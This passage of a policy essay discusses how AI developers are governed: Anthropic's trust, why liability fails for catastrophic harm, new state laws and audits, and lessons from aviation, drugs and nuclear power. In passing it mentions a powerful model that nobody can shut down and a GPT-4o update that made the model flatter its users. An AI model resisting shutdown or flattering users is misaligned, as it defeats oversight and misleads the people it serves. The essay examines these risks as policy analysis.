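The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about the guardians instead. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee. Its parent company, Unilever, lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because a large majority of investors could end the trust.

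That was in June, before the listing. Mowshowitz reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Fried has a point that trustees behave more carefully if someone can remove them. But the founders and employees own a lot of stock, so the trust is most likely to face removal when a safety decision costs them money. Fried and Reiter have only three companies to study, and Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a public fight.

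### Penalties that come too late

Juul's settlements came years after teenage vaping peaked, and Uber's penalties were tiny compared with its value. But courts could still order payments, because the companies still existed and most of the people they had harmed were alive.

Many harms from AI can be compensated and corrected afterwards. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a court can award damages and the developer can change the model. But a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus, or a powerful model that nobody can shut down, might cause damage exceeding everything the developer owned, and no payment could reverse it.

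Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10tn of damage, for an average cost of $10bn. If the company is worth $1.5tn, roughly the valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave for Anthropic before its listing, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so their average loss is $1.5bn. A release that earns them $2bn looks worthwhile to them even though it costs society five times as much. Larger fines wouldn't deter the release, since the company would already be bankrupt.

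Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every regulation. But he doesn't think liability alone is enough, and the example supports him.

The case for waiting until harm occurs is that delaying AI to prevent harm can also cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some patients whom AI could have saved would die during a delay. This is a good argument against long delays for small risks, but a much weaker one against a few months of testing when the possible harm includes millions of deaths.

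### The new checks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws aimed at large frontier developers. It also protects some whistleblowers better than federal law does. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can warn a manager, the state attorney general or a federal agency about a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. This partly addresses the concerns in the 2024 open letter from AI employees, though the protection doesn't cover going to a journalist.

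New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The fine for a first violation is up to $1m, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

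| Check | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, with auditors due by 31 December | Internal safety teams and outside auditors, both voluntary |

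Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to meet the White House's December deadline, Reuters reported on 3 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know those standards.

The audits address the first lesson most directly, because an auditor can examine practices that users of a model can't see. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Developers now release new models every few months, so many models will come out before Illinois's first audits. None of these checks requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and Congress could still override the state laws.

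### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Startups that sold taxi rides or office space may be poor guides to a technology that could kill large numbers of people. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power have long dealt with such dangers, and each offers something the startup cases lack.

American aviation learns well from mistakes. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence. Learning this way requires many flights and accidents small enough to learn from. The 737 MAX shows how approval can fail when a regulator lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. A system of auditors paid by AI companies could fail in the same way.

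Drug makers must prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. The United States began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people. A similar rule for AI would reverse the current approach, in which developers can release a model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. But a drug stays the same after its trials and treats a known disease, whereas developers keep changing their models, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and people find uses for them that trials would not have covered.

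Nuclear power is the closest comparison for harm that spreads far beyond a company's customers. American regulators station inspectors permanently at each plant, much as Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies. But the government employs the nuclear inspectors, and the plant can't send them away. Operators must also carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16bn after a serious accident. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which AI developers mostly lack.

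Strict nuclear rules also helped make new plants so expensive that American construction almost stopped for decades, while coal plants, whose pollution has killed far more people, kept running. Nuclear plants are also easier to regulate than AI models because a plant takes years to build and can't be copied, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the model in hours.

These industries are more useful for working out which rules AI needs, but they were already regulated when most of today's companies entered them. Uber, Theranos and Juul better illustrate how companies behave before the rules are in place, and most AI developers in the United States are still in that position.
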